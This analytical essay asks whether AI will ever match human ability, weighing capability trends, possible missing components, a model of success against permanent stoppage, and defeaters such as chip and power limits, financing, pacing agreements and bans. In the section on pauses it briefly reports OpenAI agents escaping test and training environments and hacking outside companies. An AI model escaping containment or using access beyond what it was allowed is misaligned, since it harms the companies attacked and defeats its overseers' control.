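One argument for the first view is that AI systems have improved quickly on almost everything that researchers have measured more than once. If METR's task length keeps doubling every four months, it would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 31 hours by November 2026, and to 12,000 hours just under three years later. That is about six years of full-time work for one person, and SpaceX took about six years to reach orbit. Epoch AI already partly automates one of its own tasks, simple chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

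AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to a November 2026 METR study that Newsroom America mentions, AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

One objection is that most of these trends come from tasks a computer can score. Developers can give a model millions of attempts at a programming problem and reward the successful ones, but they can't do that with a six-year project or a new city. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

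Jaffe and Sherburn collected some direct evidence on this objection by rerunning four of their problems without telling the models how the answers would be scored, which is closer to real research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Hiding the scoring roughly halved both multipliers, but Opus 5.0's was still more than nine times as high as Opus 4.5's, compared with eight times when both models could see their scores. In this test, at least, progress on clearly scored work carried over to vaguer work. The estimates are very uncertain because they come from only four problems. The problems also still had a definite measure of success, whereas in much of politics and management people disagree about what success would be.

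### The case for a missing component

One version of the second view is that AI systems lack continual learning. After a company has trained a language model, using the model doesn't normally change its weights. It can learn within a task, as the models in *TasteVal* did, because everything it has read so far is part of its input. When the task ends, it keeps only what it or its users have written down. It is like an engineer who takes excellent notes but can't form new long-term memories. Such an engineer could do a lot, but would have trouble developing the feel for a machine that comes from working on it for ten years.

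Another candidate is the ability to learn from few examples. A child of thirteen has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as much. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a child also sees and touches things and is born with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts with random weights. But the difference matters where examples are scarce. People developing a new orbital rocket from scratch can study only a few dozen earlier attempts in detail, and each new city is different from the last.

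Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argued that language models succeed because people have already done the hard part by turning messy problems into well-structured ones, choosing the network's design and data, and writing the prompts. In his view, the machine only has to adjust numbers. He thought such models could not solve new "insight problems", which require looking at the question in a new way.

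Roitblat's example is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. It has 62 squares, and the problem is to cover it with 31 dominoes, each covering two squares. Someone could try millions of arrangements without success. The insight is that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat accepted that a language model can repeat this solution, because people have published it, but said that a model could not find a solution that nobody knew.

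The mathematics of autumn 2026 refutes that prediction. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needed a construction that nobody had thought of, which is a clear case of new insight. The other half of Roitblat's argument has held up better. People still choose most of the problems and decide how to train the models, and current systems do worst at choosing questions. But *TasteVal* shows AI taking over some of the work he listed, since its eight problems include deciding what data to train a model on.

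The versions about continual learning and scarce examples are harder to refute, because developers can work around both problems. A company can retrain a model every few months on records of what earlier versions did, so the series of models learns even though no single model does. It can also create millions of artificial examples when real ones are scarce, as Simonds did with his simulator. If these workarounds are good enough, the missing component won't have been necessary. Otherwise, models should keep improving at whatever they can practise but stall at work with few examples and slow results. Several years without progress on judgement while coding and mathematics improved rapidly would be strong evidence that something is missing, though a falling score on one new test wouldn't settle the matter.

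### What has become of the 2025 judgement

In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested in the online resources to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that ChatGPT's design might be too shallow for the "spark" of generality. They also suggested that current AI might be missing a component and making up for it with enormous amounts of practice and memorisation. If so, they thought, a single invention might let AI learn from experience about as efficiently as people do. They noted that chatbots had limited memory of particular events, but said this wasn't the only reason ChatGPT seemed less intelligent than a human.

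Yudkowsky and Soares guessed only that GPT-5 reasoned less generally than a child, so results from later models can't disprove their guess. The same claim would be much harder to defend for the models of late 2026. No child, and hardly any adult, could have found a new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture, and memorised patterns alone can't explain the construction, because it was new. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that brute practice works in mathematics because a proof checker can mark any number of attempts. That is a fair point, but it also means that practice can produce original ideas, so "shallow" is a strange word for the result.

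Other results still fit their description. Fable 5.1 couldn't pick up a house style from many examples, and the best models miscount mugs that a child would count correctly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first over 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, materials science and law, but called it bad at software engineering. A human professional with that mix of strengths and weaknesses would be very unusual. Mowshowitz reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to do work that included starting a profitable business and doing original academic research, and now calls it "jagged AGI".

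Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether the progress since 2025 came from bigger networks, more practice or one of the breakthroughs that Yudkowsky and Soares thought might still be needed. Researchers could learn more by having the same model do one unfamiliar job for several months, with slow and ambiguous feedback, and checking whether it got better at it.

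## What could prevent it from ever happening

Premise 4 of the argument is that researchers will keep working long enough to supply everything that current AI systems lack, assuming they can. Because Yudkowsky and Soares say "at some point" and give no date, they would be wrong only if something ended the effort for good or kept it from ever succeeding.

### Defeaters

Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He therefore divides what could prevent such AI into situational defeaters, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously, and motivational defeaters, such as a loss of interest or a decision to prevent the research. He thinks that facts about AI alone can't rule out either kind, although other evidence may show how likely they are.

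Chalmers's prediction holds only "absent defeaters". It would be empty if anything that might prevent AI counted as a defeater, but he limits the term to things that stop people from using an ability they have. A broken wrist is a defeater for a concert pianist, but not for someone who never learned to play. If researchers worked on AI for several centuries, in peace and with plenty of money, and still failed, the prediction would be wrong, because no defeater would explain the failure.

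He admits that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of ability. If parity needed more electricity than the Earth could supply, one person might blame the circumstances and another might conclude that people never had the ability. The distinction matters little for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which makes no exception for defeaters.

### The odds over the long run

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much defeaters matter. Suppose that parity is feasible, and that each year brings a chance h that someone achieves it and a chance s that the effort stops for good. If neither happens, the next year starts with the same odds. The chance of ever succeeding is then:

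h / (h + s)

If the chance of success each year (h) is 2 per cent and the chance of a permanent stop (s) is 0.2 per cent, success is ten times as likely as a stop in any given year. The probability that success comes first is therefore 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The figure of 2 per cent a year is close to what the 2026 expert panel implied, since it gives a 38 per cent chance by 2050. The figure for s is a guess, because people have only ever had one technological civilisation and it hasn't ended. That figure means a permanent stop would take 500 years to arrive on average. The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

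| Yearly chance of success | Permanent stop 0.02% a year | Permanent stop 0.2% a year | Permanent stop 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 98% | 83% |
| 2% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

These figures assume that parity is feasible. Someone who has considered the arguments that no machine could have this ability, and is 90 per cent sure they fail, should lower the 91 per cent figure to about 82 per cent (0.91 × 0.9).

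A temporary pause makes little difference to the chance of ever succeeding. If all work on AI stopped for ten years while the yearly risk of a permanent stop stayed at 0.2 per cent, the chance of avoiding a permanent stop in that time would be 98 per cent. The chance of ever succeeding would therefore fall only from 91 to 89 per cent. A pause of 75 years would reduce it to 78 per cent. A pause might even raise the chance if people used the time to make a disaster less likely.

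The model is most misleading if h falls as researchers run out of easy progress. If h started at 2 per cent and halved every ten years, the chance of ever succeeding would be only about 33 per cent, even if nothing ever stopped the work. Most of that chance would come in the first few decades, so waiting longer would add little. AI progress in 2026 shows little sign of such a decline, but the model can't rule one out.

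As AI gets closer to human ability, more people may want to stop its development, and malicious users could do more harm with it. For example, someone might use an AI well short of human ability to make a biological weapon.

### Disasters and shortages

Most disasters would delay AI rather than prevent it for ever. Only human extinction, or a collapse from which nobody ever recovered, would prevent it permanently. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and Gutenberg was printing books there a hundred years later. The survivors of a nuclear war would have libraries, abandoned machines and the knowledge that computers can do mathematics, though they might find it hard to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the most accessible coal and oil.

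The supply of chips is easier to interrupt. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, so a war there could delay AI development for years. Other countries would then have a strong reason to build their own chip factories.

Electricity will limit growth in training compute sooner than many forecasts of rapid progress suggest. The world generates about 3.5 million megawatts on average, enough for 35,000 data centres like NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design. In theory, running all of them for a year would provide about 1.8 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly 350,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that level about eight years after Grok 4. Growth therefore has to slow unless chips become far more efficient.

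Slower growth would reduce h, but it wouldn't end the effort. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a single large data centre already does enough arithmetic to match many brains, and training methods keep getting more efficient. Electricity would be a permanent obstacle if matching human ability required something close to a rerun of evolution.

Written text is limited too. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B had already trained on a twentieth of that. Developers can create more practice problems for a model when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics. For work such as managing a factory, they may have to collect records slowly from real projects. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to leave AI without part of the target ability than to stop progress in every field.

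### If investors lose patience

Developers also need money, and they increasingly borrow it. On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the scale and breadth of AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI that year, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

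The Bank was worried about what an AI setback would do to the financial system, which is a different question from whether AI research would survive one. The internet survived a comparable crash between March 2000 and October 2002, when the Nasdaq share index lost about 78 per cent of its value and many internet companies closed. People went on using the internet, and later companies took over the cables that failed ones had laid. AI research also recovered from the funding cuts of the 1970s.

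In the model, a crash that cut h from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent for ten years would lower the chance of ever succeeding from 91 to about 90 per cent. The chance would fall much further if investors never came back. That seems unlikely while customers pay for AI that falls short of the target ability, since a smaller industry could fund itself from sales. A permanent loss of investment would be more plausible if the last part of the target ability cost trillions of dollars to develop and added little that anyone wanted to buy.

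### Pauses and speed limits

People could also decide to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models in response. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. The company later said this pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

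Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty of slowing down in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other side does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. An AI company that keeps going avoids falling behind if its rivals also keep going, and can gain a lead if they pause. Two companies may therefore race at full speed even if both would prefer a slower race.

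AI companies and their staff have asked for help with this problem. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government for help. The Decoder points out that the statement asks for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. A September letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website asks the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, since a company has less to fear from slowing down if it can see that its rivals are doing the same.

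In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He opposed giving up on AI altogether, because people would lose its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted laws to limit its speed. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

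Anthropic's first steps to slow down are small. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. Whether or not he is right about the danger, a six-week delay has no visible effect on whether AI ever reaches parity.

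### Limits above the human level

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

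The proposed limit on how far machines may exceed people would still allow machines to equal them. But it could delay parity, because AI is already far better than people at some things and worse at others. If companies stopped developing models that had reached the first limit by becoming too good at mathematics, those models might never learn to run a building site.

The proposal also measures progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 13 per cent has a perplexity of about 7.7 (1 divided by 0.13). Nobody knows what perplexity, if any, corresponds to the target ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or explain what would happen to a company that broke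 the rules.

On the same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what the compact should guarantee: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. An AI with the whole target ability could meet all these conditions if its makers knew how to keep it under control. If they didn't, a strict version of the compact might delay them for a long time.

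### Bans

Some campaigners want to stop AI before it matches human ability. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train or run an AI, enforced by security features built into the chips. He would allow powerful AI tools, but not systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at the level of the most capable people. He thinks the plan is practical because only a few companies make the specialised hardware.

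A fixed cap would weaken over time, however. If training kept getting three times as efficient every year, after ten years a developer could train a model within the cap that would now take 59,000 times as much computing as the cap allows. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to detect than a data centre. OpenAI also expects models from around the world, including ones anybody can download, to approach the abilities of today's best.

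MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", under which governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and agree in advance on how to shut it down. MIRI expects a shutdown to become more costly as the economy comes to depend on AI. Although the ban targets superintelligence, MIRI thinks machines with human-level generality would probably lead to it quickly, so an effective ban would have to start before AI matches human ability.

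Even these campaigners don't ask for a permanent ban. MIRI would keep one until people can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers. Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it understands and can govern them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. In the model, these are long pauses. A ban would become permanent only if people never met its conditions, or grew used to living without such machines and stopped wanting them.

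### Technologies that people gave up

People have held back other technologies, such as human cloning. Researchers in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and a Chinese team reported two cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning a person is therefore probably possible, but nobody is known to have done it, and many countries forbid it. There is little pressure to repeal these laws, because couples who can't conceive usually have safer options and a cloned child would bring no profit to a company or advantage to an army.

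Bans on human genetic engineering have already failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although most scientists considered this unacceptable. A court sent him to prison, but only after the twins were born. A ban can prevent something from ever happening only if it holds everywhere and indefinitely, because a single success is enough to make a prediction that it will happen "at some point" true.

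Supersonic passenger flight is a more complicated example. The US Congress stopped paying for an American airliner in 1971, and two years later the government banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 but burned too much fuel for most airlines. So people lost interest in supersonic travel after achieving it. If AI likewise matched people for a few years and then proved too expensive to keep running, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would still be true.

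Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because governments wanted them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly ran an enormous programme for about twenty years. A secret AI project would be easier to find if it needed a large data centre, but not if better methods eventually let it run on a small one.

### Whether the incentive to build AI is stronger

The incentive to build AI is stronger than it was for any of these technologies. Aguirre points out that companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual economic output by automating labour. Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. AI also earns money while it is still being developed, which cloning never did.

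Fear of AI could also become stronger. Nobody thought a cloned baby might kill everyone, whereas MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction from AI above 90 per cent unless governments act soon. A government that shared this view would have no reason to race, because it would expect extinction whoever won. The prisoner's dilemma would disappear, because each country would be better off stopping whatever the others did. But this works only if every government able to build such a machine is convinced, and Amodei, for one, believes careful developers can make the risks very small.

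Yudkowsky and Soares, who reviewed MIRI's essay, want development to stop, so they can't think that parity is inevitable. Their claim makes most sense as a prediction of what will happen if people keep trying, which is consistent with wanting them to stop. If governments adopted MIRI's ban and never found a safe way to lift it, AI might never match the human ability behind technological civilisation, even if all the arguments that machines can have that ability were correct.
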